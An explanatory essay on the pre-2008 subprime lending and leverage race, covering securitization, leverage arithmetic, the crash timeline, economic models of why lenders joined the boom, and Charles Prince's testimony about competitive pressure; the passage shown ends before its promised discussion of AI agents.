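# The subprime and leverage race before 2008: risk-taking that paid until it collapsed, and what it implies for AI agents

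## The lending boom of 2002–2007 and what "defection" means here

The subprime boom was a rapid expansion of US mortgage lending that began around 2002, peaked in 2005 and 2006, and ended in 2007. Lenders made far more subprime mortgages (loans to people with weak credit records) than before, eased their lending conditions, and sold most of the loans to investors. House prices rose for most of the period. When they stopped rising, borrowers defaulted in large numbers, and the losses brought down first the specialist lenders and then some of the large financial firms that had bought the loans with borrowed money. By autumn 2008, the US government was rescuing several of the biggest of those firms.

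An aggressive lender expanded in these years through heavy borrowing or lax standards, and a cautious lender gave up business rather than do so. Most firms were a mixture. Bank of America stopped making subprime loans in 2001, but in *Testimony to Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (FCIC)* (2010), its chief executive, Brian Moynihan, admitted to severe losses on second mortgages to borrowers with good credit.

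People with good credit also got loans on loose terms, known in the trade as Alt-A. Lenders sold what critics called exotic mortgages. Some needed no proof of income, some had a low introductory rate that later jumped, and some let the borrower pay less than the interest due, so that the debt grew every month. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *The Mortgage Machine*, a chapter from the official inquiry into the crash, describes how lenders turned these niche products into riskier versions for the mass market.

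### From the broker to the CDO

In the decades before the 1970s, a bank or savings association typically kept the mortgage loans it made and took the loss if a borrower defaulted. By 2006, most subprime loans passed through a chain of firms, many of which earned their money when the loan moved along, whether or not the borrower repaid it.

A broker found the borrower, took the application to a lender, and lost no money if the borrower later defaulted. Richard Bitner (2010), who owned a company that bought subprime loans through brokers from 2000 to 2005, told the inquiry that a broker typically earned 2 to 3 points on such a loan. A point is 1% of the amount lent, so a $400,000 mortgage brought in about $10,000. The borrower paid part of this as a fee. The lender paid the rest as a reward for selling a higher interest rate than the borrower needed to pay. If the going rate was 9%, a broker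 who sold a loan at 9.5% earned one point from the lender, and one who sold it at 10.25% earned two.

The lender approved the application and put up the money, much of it borrowed from a bank. *Understanding the Securitization of Subprime Mortgage Credit* (Ashcraft and Schuermann, 2008) gives the example of a bank that lends $9 million against $10 million of mortgages, leaving the mortgage firm to find the other $1 million. The trade called this warehouse lending because the loans were stored only until they were sold. In another example from the paper, the lender sells loans with a face value of $100 million for $102 million, because the buyer expects to earn interest on them, and keeps the $2 million difference. Bitner's company at first made more than that, taking in 4 to 5 points on each loan before expenses and earning a 30% to 35% return on investment.

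The buyer in that sale was an arranger, often an investment bank and sometimes the lender's own securities business. In a process called securitization, the arranger moved thousands of loans into a trust, a separate legal entity protected from the lender's bankruptcy, and the trust sold bonds to investors, who would receive the borrowers' payments. The arranger earned fees, plus whatever investors paid for the bonds above their face value. It also hired a rating agency to grade the bonds, so the seller paid for the opinion that the buyer relied on. A servicer collected the monthly payments and kept between 0.25% and 0.5% of the loan balance a year.

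The trust sold bonds in several layers, or tranches, with different claims on the same money. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Securitization and the Mortgage Crisis* (2010) gives a simple example in which the top layer, rated AAA (the highest rating), makes up 92% of the bonds, an AA layer 3%, a BBB layer 4%, and an unrated residual layer 1%. If the mortgages lose 4% of their value, the residual layer absorbs the first percentage point and becomes worthless. The BBB layer absorbs the other three points and loses three quarters of its principal. Holders of the AA and AAA bonds are paid in full. A pool of risky loans could therefore yield mostly AAA bonds.

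A collateralized debt obligation (CDO) repeated the process on the lower layers. A bank gathered BBB bonds from many securitizations into a new trust and issued new tranches against them, again with AAA bonds at the top. The super-senior tranche, which was paid first, seemed almost riskless to bankers. The bank and the manager who chose the bonds both took fees.

The arithmetic held only as long as the BBB bonds did not all fail together, and by the middle of the decade they were very likely to, because they rested on similar loans made in the same months across the same states. *Collateral Damage* (Cordell, Huang and Williams, 2012) calculates that losses of 8% on the underlying mortgages would wipe out a typical BBB subprime bond. Forecasters in early 2007 expected losses of 3% to 5%. If losses reached roughly twice the forecast, a CDO built from such bonds would be worthless, including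 its AAA layers. The paper counts 727 CDOs of the relevant type, with a face value of $641 billion, and estimates that $420 billion of that will be lost. Banks issued almost two thirds of these CDOs in 2006 and 2007, when the housing market was already turning.

A chain like this one encourages moral hazard, which means taking more risk because another party will bear part of the loss. Patricia Lindsay, a former fraud specialist at the lender New Century, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that a good loan had once been "one that pays" and had become "one that could be sold". As a safeguard, lenders usually promised to buy back any loan that broke the stated standards or defaulted soon after the sale, though Ashcraft and Schuermann point out that such a promise is worth no more than the capital of the firm that makes it. Many firms also kept much of the risk. In 2010, the inquiry's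 staff called it an open empirical question how far selling loans had made lending worse.

### What leverage does to profits and losses

Leverage is the ratio of a firm's assets to its own capital, or equity. Suppose two firms each hold $1 million of mortgage bonds and earn 1% a year on them, or $10,000, after borrowing costs. The first firm has leverage of 12 to 1, so it has put in about $83,300 of its own money and earns a 12% return on it. The second has leverage of 30 to 1, so it has put in only about $33,300 and earns 30%.

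The return on equity is the leverage multiplied by the margin on the assets. The fall in asset values that wipes out the equity is 1 divided by the leverage, or 8.3% for the first firm and 3.3% for the second. Year after year, the second firm reports two and a half times the first firm's return on equity from identical bonds, but those reports don't show how small a fall in asset values would ruin it. Tail risk is a small chance of a very large loss, which ordinary yearly results don't show.

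The figure of 30 to 1 is plausible. Moynihan told the inquiry that investment banks ran at that level or well above it, while regulators held bank holding companies such as Bank of America to about 16 to 1. The comparison flattered his own firm, and economists dispute how far leverage rose before 2007. The debt's maturity also mattered. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that some firms depended on tens of billions of dollars in loans that they had to renew every night. Such a firm can fail while it still has some equity, because creditors who doubt its assets for even a day or two can refuse to renew the loans.

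### The boom and the crash, 2002 to 2009

The table shows US mortgage lending in billions of dollars, using data from Ashcraft and Schuermann. "Agency" loans are mostly those that met the standards of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that buy and guarantee mortgages. The last column compares the subprime securities issued in a year with the subprime loans made, a rough measure of the share of those loans that lenders sold.

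| Year | Subprime | Alt-A | Agency | Share of subprime sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 231 | 68 | 1,898 | 53% |
| 2003 | 335 | 85 | 2,690 | 58% |
| 2004 | 540 | 200 | 1,345 | 67% |
| 2005 | 625 | 380 | 1,180 | 74% |
| 2006 | 600 | 400 | 1,040 | 75% |

Mortgage lending shifted toward riskier loans in 2004. Falling interest rates had set off a wave of refinancing among ordinary borrowers, and when it ended, agency lending fell by half in a single year. Lenders and arrangers that had expanded to meet that demand still needed loans to sell. Subprime lending grew by about 60% that year, and Alt-A lending more than doubled. Until 2003, 8% to 12% of all new mortgages had gone into securities issued without a government-sponsored guarantee. By 2006 the share was 38%, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. Subprime loans alone made up 23.5% of all mortgage lending in 2006, according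 to the Commission's *Graphics*.

House prices peaked in 2006 or at the start of 2007, depending on the index. The price of an existing home rose from $135,800 in the second quarter of 1998 to a high of $227,100 in the second quarter of 2006, according to Realtors' figures in the notes of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. The federal index used in Federal Reserve History's *The Great Recession and Its Aftermath* peaked some months later.

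The specialist lenders failed first. New Century, the second-largest subprime lender of 2006, announced on 7 February 2007 that it had to restate its accounts, and it filed for bankruptcy on 2 April. Dozens of others failed in the first half of that year. Ashcraft and Schuermann attribute these failures largely to the warehouse banks, which asked for more collateral than the lenders could find. The trouble then reached Bear Stearns, one of the five big investment banks, which stopped withdrawals from a mortgage hedge fund on 7 June and liquidated two such funds on 31 July (both dates are from the Minneapolis Fed's *Post-Crisis Use of Financial Market Data in Bank Supervision*, 2012).

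The funding freeze began in August 2007. On August 9, the French bank BNP Paribas froze three funds because it could no longer value their subprime holdings, according to the New York Fed's *Financial Turmoil Timeline*. Investors pulled back from asset-backed commercial paper, which is short-term borrowing against pools of loans, and the amount outstanding fell by nearly $400 billion by the end of the year.

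Bear Stearns itself collapsed on 16 March 2008 after losing $16 billion in cash in four days, and its rival JPMorgan Chase bought it. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Timeline on the Great Recession*, the government took over Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac on 7 September, the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on the 15th, and the Federal Reserve bailed out the insurer AIG on the 16th. On 3 October President Bush signed a $700 billion rescue programme into law, though the sum authorized is a poor guide to the final cost. The cleanup continued through 2009, when Bank of America, which by then owned the large mortgage lender Countrywide, changed the terms of more than 440,000 home loans.

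### Where the word "defection" fits and where it strains

In game theory, a player defects by abandoning a course that would benefit everyone if all followed it, in order to gain a private advantage. In lending, defection means taking a risk that rivals have so far avoided, where the lender keeps the gain and others bear part of the cost. A lender can defect without breaking any signed agreement.

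Some of the lending Bitner described in his testimony closely matches this. Subprime lenders had norms based on records of past defaults, though they had no pact. One norm was to require a down payment from anyone with a credit score under 580. Residential Funding (RFC), part of the finance company GMAC, was known as the careful firm in the business. As Wall Street banks moved into subprime, RFC fell from the top five buyers of such loans to the edge of the top twenty, and in 2003 it tried to win back its share by offering loans with no down payment at a score of 560. The loans did so badly that RFC withdrew the offer almost at once. But it kept competing, and Ashcraft and Schuermann rank it seventh among issuers of subprime securities in 2006.

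RFC's offer was a self-limiting defection, in which the defector's own costs force it to reverse course or leave the market. The price war that began around the same time looks more like self-reinforcing defection, in which the gains strengthen the defector and pull others in. New Century and another large lender, Argent, charged rates that Bitner considered too low for the risk, and his company cut its margins to keep its customers. The biggest lenders could hold out longest because they turned loans into securities themselves and kept the profit that smaller firms passed on to the buyers of their loans. Charles Prince, the head of Citigroup, was describing this sort of pressure in 2007 when he said that you have to dance while the music plays.

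Outsiders shared the losses. Investors held bonds that failed, and inflated house prices harmed people who had never dealt with a subprime lender. Half of the property valuations that Bitner's company reviewed were too high by up to 10%, which the buyers of its loans would still accept, and the rest were too high by more than that. Each inflated sale was then used as evidence for the next valuation in the same neighbourhood, so a careful bank lending there would have relied on those prices too.

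"Defection" fits less well once we consider what people believed. Foote, Gerardi and Willen (2012) reject the popular story that financial insiders deceived borrowers and investors. They argue that people on both sides made sensible decisions given their beliefs about house prices, but that those beliefs turned out to be far too optimistic. The banks' behaviour gives this some support. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *The Madness*, the firms that built CDOs increasingly kept the senior tranches for themselves, and executives at Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS apparently did not accept, or perhaps even understand, the risk in them. A firm that knowingly passes its losses to others does not usually keep large amounts of the product itself. Moynihan makes the same point about the investment banks that failed, although he had an interest in denying that his industry had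 duped its customers.

Others in the trade were more aware of the problems. Bitner says that by late 2004 he and many of his colleagues thought the business's risks outweighed its rewards, and that more than 70% of the loan files brokers sent him from 2003 to 2005 were in some way deceptive or misleading. He said this after the crash and after writing a book of confessions. His account probably includes some hindsight, but he had seen the loan files at the time.

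A lender can meet the definition of defection while sincerely thinking its loans are safe, because the definition depends on who gains and who bears the losses. Motive still matters for judging whether competition caused the damage. If lenders simply misjudged house prices, they might have made much the same loans without competitors. If they saw the danger but kept lending because rivals were taking their customers, then competition was the cause, and a rule binding all of them could have prevented much of the damage. Timing complicates this judgment, since a firm that loosened its standards in 2006 was mostly doing what its rivals already did.

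How much we can learn from the episode about other races, including the current race to release AI agents, depends on three factual questions. Did the risk-taking pay for the firms, their shareholders and the people who ran them? Who bore the losses when the loans went bad? And did restraint eventually pay, leaving a lender that turned away business in 2005 better off by 2010 than if it had joined in? The answer to one question does not settle the others. A firm can go bankrupt after its executives have collected years of bonuses, and a cautious lender can survive the crash but still fail to win back customers from a reckless rival that was rescued with public money.

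## Economic models of why a lender joins a boom it may not survive

A lender that joins a boom risks its own survival. Most economic models explain this choice by identifying a person or group, inside the firm or close to it, that comes out ahead even when the firm as a whole does not. The main rival explanation assumes that lenders and investors never thought about the bad outcome. An invented example with two banks shows how far the interests of a bank's owners and its manager can diverge.

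### Two banks over five years

Both banks start with equity of 100 and retain their profits. The cautious bank earns 10% every year. The aggressive bank earns 20% in a good year, but each year it has a 15% chance of a crash that wipes out its equity for good.

After five years the cautious bank has 161. The aggressive bank has a 44% chance (0.85 to the fifth power) of avoiding a crash and ending with 249; otherwise it has nothing. Its expected equity, the probability-weighted average of the two outcomes, is only about 110. Owners who want the highest expected equity should choose the cautious bank, and owners who also dislike risk have even more reason to.

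Now suppose that each bank pays its manager 5% of the year's profit, and that a manager whose bank crashes gets nothing in that year or later. For simplicity, the bonus does not reduce the bank's equity. The cautious manager collects 3.1 over the five years. The aggressive manager has an 85% chance of a first-year bonus of 1.0 and a 44% chance of a fifth-year bonus of 2.1, and the five bonuses total 4.4 on average. The aggressive manager can therefore expect to earn about 45% more than the cautious one, even though the aggressive bank is worse for its owners.

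The owners do better on average at the aggressive bank only if the yearly chance of a crash is below 8.3%, but the manager does better there until the chance reaches about 25%. Between those two figures, the manager gains from a risk that well-informed owners would refuse.

If a hundred banks choose the aggressive course and their crashes are unrelated, about 44 will survive five years, and each will be 50% larger than any cautious bank. But mortgage lenders all depended on house prices, so it is more realistic to assume that either all hundred crash together or none do. In that case, there is a 44% chance that after five years every aggressive bank is ahead and no cautious manager has seen any benefit from holding back.

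### Losses that fall on creditors

Shareholders have limited liability, which means they can lose no more than they put in. Suppose each bank has also borrowed 900, and so holds assets of 1,000, and a crash destroys 200 of the aggressive bank's assets. Its shareholders lose their 100 and its creditors lose the other 100.

If the yearly crash risk is 5% instead of 15%, the aggressive bank's shareholders gain 14 a year on average (95% of 20, less 5% of 100), against 10 at the cautious bank. The aggressive bank's creditors lose 5 a year on average, so the two groups together gain only 9. The shareholders prefer the riskier course, although it produces less in total, because the creditors bear part of the loss. Economists call this risk-shifting.

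Creditors who understand the danger will charge for it. At the original crash risk of 15%, they stand to lose 15 a year on average. To cover that, they would need about 17.6 in extra interest in each year without a crash, which would cut the aggressive bank's good-year profit from 20 to 2.4. The manager would then gain nothing from the strategy either. But if creditors expect the government to repay them, they have no reason to ask for the extra interest, and the bank keeps its 20. The expectation of a rescue therefore lowers the aggressive bank's borrowing costs every year, long before any rescue takes place.

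Rescuing the creditors does not make the 15% gamble attractive to shareholders, who still lose their 100 in a crash. To do as well on average as the cautious bank's owners, they would have to keep about 53% of their equity in a rescue. If the true risk was high, limited liability alone cannot explain why owners went along. Either the managers were serving themselves, or people thought the risk was far smaller than it was.

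### Tail risk that passes for skill

Owners might try to correct the manager's incentives by changing the pay. The table shows what the two managers can expect from their first five years under different pay arrangements.

| Manager's pay | Cautious bank | Aggressive bank |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of profit, paid every year | 3.1 | 4.4 |
| The same, held back to the end of year 5 and forfeited in a crash | 3.1 | 3.3 |
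| The same, held back to the end of year 6 | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| 5% of profit, minus 5% of any loss of equity | 3.1 | 0.5 |

Holding the bonuses back for the full five years removes most of the aggressive manager's advantage, but removes all of it only if the manager must also survive a sixth year at the same risk. A manager who shares losses as well as profits wants what the owners want. Loss-sharing is hard to enforce, because after a crash the manager would have to return every past bonus and pay in another 5.

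The owners may not even know that they need such a contract, because they can't tell from good results how the manager got them. Foster and Young (2007), in *The Hedge Fund Game*, show how easily an unskilled manager can produce such results. Their invented manager, Oz, raises $100 million for a hedge fund, a lightly regulated investment pool. He sells 111 promises to pay $1 million each if the stock market rises by more than a certain amount within the year. The chance of that is 10%, so each promise sells for its fair price of $100,000. Oz puts all the money, about $111 million, into one-year government bills paying 4%.

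In nine years out of ten he owes nothing, and the fund grows to about $115.5 million. In the tenth he pays out $111 million and leaves his investors with $4.5 million. Oz charges the usual fees of 2% of the fund each year and 20% of any return above the bill rate. Over five years he can expect to collect more than $19 million. He has a 59% chance of reaching the end without a crash, in which case nobody learns what he was doing.

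Foster and Young prove a general version. Let *x* be the factor by which a manager wants to outgrow a benchmark, so *x* = 1.1 means ending the year with 10% more than the benchmark would have given. The manager sells promises that each pay 1 with probability 1 − 1/*x*, at the fair price of 1 − 1/*x*. A fund of size 1 can cover exactly *x* promises, because its initial 1 plus the proceeds from selling them equals *x*. With probability 1/*x* the fund pays nothing and keeps *x*, and otherwise it loses everything. On average it gains nothing over the benchmark. Yet a manager with no skill has a 1/1.1⁵, or 62%, chance of beating the benchmark by 10% five years running.

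The later article *Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers* (Foster and Young, 2010) examines reforms that regulators were discussing after the crash. Delaying bonuses, or clawing them back after losses, does not stop this kind of gaming unless investors can also see the manager's positions and strategies. *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling* quotes a 2008 remark by the economist Raghuram Rajan, who called the result of such gaming "fake alpha". In finance, alpha means returns that come from skill.

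Mortgage lending is slower and clumsier than selling options, but a lender can get a similar pattern of results by lowering its standards. Weak borrowers pay higher interest every year, and the losses arrive together when house prices fall. A bank that holds super-senior CDO tranches resembles Oz even more closely, since it earns a little extra for bearing tail risk. Neither lender nor bank needs to intend deception. Foster and Young point out that a manager who wrongly believes in his skill will choose the same strategies as a con artist, because the fees reward both in the same way.

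### Why rivals' behaviour matters

In the models so far, a bank would take the same risks if it had no competitors. Rajan (1994), in *Why Bank Credit Policies Fluctuate*, explains how a manager's choice can depend on what other banks do. The managers in his model have short horizons and care about their reputations. *Portfolio and financing adjustments for US banks* sets out his two main assumptions: a bank can inflate its reported earnings for a while without investors noticing, and investors put less weight on a manager's ability in a recession, when they expect every bank to do badly.

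When a property developer can no longer repay a bank, the bank's manager can either end the loan and report a loss or lend the developer more. Lending more keeps the interest arriving and the reported profit up, but the final loss will probably be larger. Hiding the loss is tempting when rivals are reporting good profits, because admitting it would make the manager look incompetent. If rivals are reporting losses too, investors blame the economy, so the manager has little to lose by admitting it.

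Each bank that hides its losses therefore gives the others a reason to hide theirs. Credit stays easy for too long, and then many banks tighten at once when bad news affecting all of them gives them an excuse. Rajan's evidence comes from the New England banking crisis of the early 1990s. The model applies better to banks that keep their loans than to those that sell them within weeks, though subprime lenders that had promised to buy back bad loans also had losses they could delay admitting.

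A different kind of competition can lower standards without any concealment. *Lending Booms and Lending Standards* (Dell'Ariccia and Marquez, 2006) models banks that each know their own past customers but not those of other banks. When a stranger applies for a loan, the bank cannot tell whether the applicant is a new borrower or one a rival has already refused. It can protect itself with a test, such as a demand for collateral, but the test drives away some good customers.

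Suppose, as an invented example, that 10% of newcomers default and 40% of rejected borrowers do. In an ordinary year a bank sees 60 newcomers and 40 rejected borrowers, so 22% of its applicants would default. In a boom it sees 360 newcomers and the same 40 rejected borrowers, and the figure falls to 13%. Applicants are safer on average only because more of them are newcomers, but this still makes the test less useful. A bank that insists on it loses customers to rivals that have dropped it.

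As the test disappears, banks lend more, the quality of their loans falls, and their profits fall too. Dell'Ariccia and Marquez also find a higher risk of financial instability. Yet in their model, the total benefit to borrowers and banks is larger when standards are lower, partly because the test had kept out some good borrowers. A fall in lending standards is therefore not enough to show that competition did harm.

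### Rescues that come only if many fail together

Governments rarely rescue a small bank that fails alone, because a healthier bank can buy it. When many banks fail at once, few buyers are left, and a rescue may be the least bad option. Acharya and Yorulmazer (2006) show in *Too many to fail* that this gives banks a reason to take the same risks as one another.

The reasoning fits into one line of algebra if we strip the model down to two banks, each with a probability *p* of failing. A bank that fails alone gets nothing, and the survivor buys it cheaply for a gain of *G*. If both fail, the government steps in and each bank's owners receive *B*. When the banks take unrelated risks, the chance that both fail is *p*², and the chance that a given bank survives to buy the other is *p*(1 − *p*). When they take the same risk, they fail together with probability *p*. The advantage of copying the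 other bank is then

*pB* − [*p*²*B* + *p*(1 − *p*)*G*] = *p*(1 − *p*)(*B* − *G*).

A bank gains by copying a rival's lending when being rescued if both fail is worth more to it than the chance to buy the rival's assets cheaply if only the rival fails. A government could remove this incentive by promising never to rescue banks, but bankers know it would want to break that promise once both had failed. Acharya and Yorulmazer find that the incentive to herd is strongest for small banks, because a big bank may expect help even if it fails alone, while a small bank can expect it only if others fail too.

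Farhi and Tirole (2012), in *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts*, study cheap credit for the whole economy, a form of help that a central bank cannot aim at particular firms. In their model, banks first decide how much to invest and how much cash to keep in reserve. In a later crisis, every project needs fresh money to continue, and the central bank decides whether to cut interest rates far enough that banks without reserves can borrow what they need. A cut does much harm however few banks need it, because it also finances worthless projects elsewhere and damages the central bank's credibility. It is therefore worthwhile only if many banks are in trouble.

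In one example that meets the model's conditions, a crisis has a 20% chance, a project returns 10% of its cost early on, and a bank can borrow against half of the project's cost in a crisis. A bank with 100 of its own money can invest 167 if it holds enough cash to finish its projects in a crisis. If it holds no cash, it can invest 200, but without a rescue it loses everything in a crisis, so it completes only 160 on average and would do better to hold the cash. If the central bank rescues it by cutting rates in a crisis, the bank without cash always completes the full 200, and a cautious rival completes about a sixth less.

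So both outcomes can sustain themselves. Bankers who expect the central bank to be tough hold cash, so it has nobody to rescue, while bankers who expect it to be soft hold none, which leaves it little choice but to rescue them. Farhi and Tirole write that "it is unwise to play safely while everyone else gambles," and cite Charles Prince's remark about dancing as an illustration. Of all the models here, theirs comes closest to self-reinforcing defection, because every bank that gives up its reserves makes it safer for the next one to do so.

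In the basic model, breaking up large banks would not reduce the pressure for a rescue, since a hundred small banks with the same exposure create as much pressure as ten large ones. Requiring every bank to hold a minimum cash reserve would remove that pressure, because no bank would then need rescuing. The paper's main real-world example is conduits, companies with almost no equity that banks set up outside their own accounts to hold loans and bonds. The conduits borrowed for less than a month on average, and the banks promised to lend to them if that borrowing dried up. In January 2007 this borrowing equalled 77% of Citibank's equity and 201% of the equity of the Dutch bank ABN Amro.

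These figures show that both banks were exposed to a funding freeze, but not that anyone at either one was counting on a rescue. The model depends on at least some expectation of a rescue.

### Riding a boom that everyone expects to end

Even traders who are sure that prices are too high and expect no help may choose to stay in the market. Abreu and Brunnermeier (2003), in *Bubbles and Crashes*, assume that an asset's price rises above its true value at some unknown date, while enthusiasts keep buying. Professional traders discover the overpricing one after another, and none knows whether she is among the first or the last. The price collapses once a certain share of the professionals have sold, or at a final date if too few sell before then.

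A trader who waits a little longer gains the difference between the asset's growth rate *g* and the safe interest rate *r*. She also risks losing the part of the price that is pure bubble, a fraction β. If *h* is her estimate of the chance of a crash per year, she should sell once

*h* > (*g* − *r*)/β.

Suppose an asset's price grows 10 percentage points a year faster than the safe rate, and a bubble accounts for 40% of that price. An investor should then stay in as long as she thinks the yearly chance of a crash is below 25%.

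The bubble could never form in a simpler model where all the traders knew the latest date it could burst. Each would plan to sell just before that date, then just before the others did, and so on back to the beginning. This reasoning is weaker when professionals discover the overpricing at different times, because even if they all know that the price is too high, none can be sure how many others know it. The bubble grows larger when the discoveries are more spread out, when more sellers are needed to burst it, and when the price is rising faster.

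The crash may follow news that matters very little, as long as everyone sees it at the same moment and expects the others to sell. If too few sell, the traders who left buy back in, and the bubble is stronger for a while.

Abreu and Brunnermeier describe two fund managers from the internet bubble of the late 1990s. Stanley Druckenmiller, who ran the $8.2 billion Quantum Fund, knew that technology stocks were overpriced but held them too long, and he resigned in April 2000 after heavy losses. "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth," he said. The manager of the Tiger fund also thought the stocks were overpriced and refused to buy them, but the fund's returns fell behind and it closed. The authors note that they could add to their model a penalty for lagging behind the market, which professional managers do face, without changing the structure of their results.

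The model only partly fits lending. A mortgage company that sells its loans within weeks can leave the market almost as quickly as a trader, but a bank holding thirty-year mortgages cannot.

### Lenders who do not think of the bad outcome

All of these accounts assume that somebody understands the risk, or at least behaves as if they did. *Neglected Risks, Financial Innovation, and Financial Fragility* (Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny, 2012) drops that assumption. In its model, an asset has three possible outcomes (growth, a downturn and a recession), but people consider only the two most likely and ignore the recession. Investors' demand for completely safe bonds also exceeds the supply, so banks make new ones out of the risky asset.

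Suppose that the asset pays 120 in growth, 90 in a downturn and 60 in a recession. A bank could promise investors 60 and be certain of paying. But since nobody is thinking about a recession, a promise of 90 looks just as safe, so the bank sells claims that promise 90. In a recession the holders would get only 67 cents on the dollar. Then some mildly bad news makes investors think about a recession. It may still be unlikely, but investors who wanted complete safety no longer have it. They all try to sell, and the banks lack the money to buy everything back. The price falls far more than the news justifies, even if nobody has borrowed.

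In the two-bank example, this theory changes only the estimate of risk, not the pay contract. If everyone at the aggressive bank puts the yearly chance of a crash at 2%, they expect its equity to grow by 17.6% a year on average, and the owners want the same strategy as the manager. Experience would correct them only slowly. A bank with a 2% yearly risk has a 90% chance of going five years without a crash, and a bank with a 15% risk has a 44% chance, so five good years are only about twice as likely if the optimists are right. In a later paper, *Neglected Risks: The Psychology of Financial Crises*, the same three economists describe people who learn even less well. They become overconfident after a run of good news, keep their view through a few bad reports, and change it abruptly after enough of them.

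The 2012 paper casts doubt on the view that banks were gambling on a rescue. Before the summer of 2007, markets treated AAA mortgage bonds as safe, lenders accepted them as collateral at close to full value, and insurance against a big bank's default was cheap. The cheap insurance is weak evidence, because it would also have been cheap if people expected the government to protect the bank's creditors. An expected rescue explains the other two facts less well, since a hedge fund that borrowed against mortgage bonds had little claim on public help.

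The paper also describes a similar, earlier surprise. In the early 1990s, banks had built mortgage securities that would hold their value as long as homeowners didn't repay early more often than they had in the past. Interest rates then fell sharply, homeowners refinanced in unprecedented numbers, and many of the firms that had designed or insured the securities lost money themselves.

Mistaken beliefs and bad incentives can also work together. Gennaioli and colleagues consider a version of their model in which banks see the recession coming but investors still ignore it. Under a broad range of conditions, the banks keep selling the supposedly safe bonds because they make more money that way than by saving their money for the crash. The same could happen inside a firm if a trader understands the risk but the board does not.

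*Foreseen Risks* offers another explanation, which assumes neither bad incentives nor bias. It argues that banks lend more riskily at some points in the cycle because changing economic conditions alter the value of their future business, and a bank with less future profit to protect loses less by failing.

### Predictions that tell the models apart

Several of the models fit the broad facts of 2002–2007, namely easier loans, high profits and a sudden end. They differ more on the details in this table.

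| Explanation | What it predicts that the others do not |
|---|---|
| Risk-shifting by owners | The lenders with the least equity left take the most risk, even if they have no rivals |
| Tail risk that passes for skill (Foster and Young) | Disclosing managers' positions restrains them more than delaying their pay |
| Hidden losses (Rajan) | Banks admit old losses at about the same time, once others' losses give them an excuse |
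| Unfamiliar borrowers (Dell'Ariccia and Marquez) | Standards fall most where many applicants are new to every bank |
| Too many to fail (Acharya and Yorulmazer) | Small banks copy the risks of others more than large ones do |
| Untargeted rescues (Farhi and Tirole) | Banks may hold less cash when they expect a crisis to hit more of them |
| Riding the bubble (Abreu and Brunnermeier) | Those who discover the overpricing first sell first, and well before the crash if they discovered it early |
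| Neglected risk (Gennaioli and colleagues) | Insiders are as surprised as their customers, and prices collapse even where nobody has borrowed |

The fact that banks kept their own senior CDO tranches suggests that they believed in them, but it is not decisive. A manager whose bonus depended on this year's profit would also want to hold such tranches, for which Farhi and Tirole borrow the phrase "economic catastrophe bonds." To tell which explanation is right, we need to know what the same people did with their own money, which their pay contracts did not control.

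The explanations also differ on whether lenders would have welcomed a rule restraining all of them. Dell'Ariccia and Marquez describe a trap in which banks loosen their standards one after another and end up with lower profits, so a binding rule could help the banks, though it might hurt good borrowers. The banks in Farhi and Tirole's model do best when all of them gamble and the public covers the losses, and the traders in Abreu and Brunnermeier's model profit from the enthusiasts who buy from them, so both groups would lobby against such a rule. Lenders who have neglected the risk would also oppose it, in good faith, because they would see only the business they lost.

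## What executives and internal documents said about pressure from rivals

At least one banker, Charles Prince, says he asked for a rule that would restrain everybody. Prince ran Citigroup, then one of the world's largest banks, from October 2003 until November 2007. His remark about dancing is often quoted about the mortgage boom, although he was talking about a different business.

In July 2007, Citigroup's chief executive, Charles Prince, denied in an interview with the Financial Times in Japan that the bank was pulling back from lending to private equity firms, which buy companies mostly with borrowed money. Bankers call this leveraged lending because the companies end up with heavy debt. Prince said that things would be complicated "when the music stops, in terms of liquidity", meaning when money became hard to borrow, but "as long as the music is playing, you've got to get up and dance".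 Time magazine quoted the interview the same day. He thought so much money was available that the trouble in subprime mortgages would not end the lending boom.

### The buyout loans and the appeal to regulators

Prince explained the remark to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission twice in 2010. In a private session on 17 March, transcribed in the Commission's *Interview of Charles O. Prince* (2010), he said that private equity firms had pushed the banks into lending on terms that were bad for the banks. He thought no large bank could stop making such loans on its own, and competition law barred the banks from agreeing to stop together. He said that if he had phoned his counterparts to propose it, lawyers would have told him he was going to jail.

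Prince gave another reason at the public hearing on 8 April. He said that a bank that refused to take part could not expect to have any bankers left, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by the blog Naked Capitalism. Bill Thomas, the Commission's vice-chairman, compared him to a lemming. RealClearMarkets' *Commissioners Blast 2 Former Top Executives at Citigroup* (2010) reports that Prince again denied that the remark had been about mortgages.

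Prince also told the hearing that he had asked regulators to intervene. The writer at Naked Capitalism wanted evidence of this, and Henry Paulson, then Treasury secretary, provides some in his memoir. He describes a dinner for bank chiefs at the New York Fed on 26 June 2007. By his account, Prince asked whether regulators could order the banks to stop taking all these risks, given the pressure of competition. The Commission's lawyer read this passage to Prince in March 2010, and Prince confirmed it. He added that his request concerned loans to private equity firms. He had wanted the Fed and the Treasury to make the banks tighten their terms, because the banks could neither withdraw alone nor agree to withdraw together.

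Prince probably did ask for a limit on lending, since Paulson had little reason to invent a request that reflects poorly on the officials who heard it. However, both accounts date from about three years after the dinner, and agreeing with a passage read aloud is weaker evidence than remembering it unprompted. If Prince did ask, he did so privately only weeks before he publicly promised to keep lending, which is how a banker would behave if he felt trapped in a race.

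But he asked very late. By his own account, leveraged loans going bad were the biggest worry in Citigroup's investment bank that summer. An order to tighten terms would not have released the bank from loans it had already promised. He may also have disliked the terms of the loans without realizing how much the bank would lose if nobody wanted to buy them. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2010) published extracts from the minutes of a 2007 meeting of bank supervisors, who had concluded that Citigroup's senior management "did not fully appreciate" the market risk of the buyout loans it had lined up.

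The word "impossible" also suited Prince because it excused him from blame, but his claim has some merit. He told the Commission that the problem with leveraged loans involved both the side of the investment bank that made loans and the side that earned fees for advising companies. A bank that refused to finance a buyout might therefore have lost the advisory fees as well as the interest, and then the people who brought in those fees. But Citigroup had stayed out of another popular business for years.

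### The mortgages Citigroup refused and the bonds it kept

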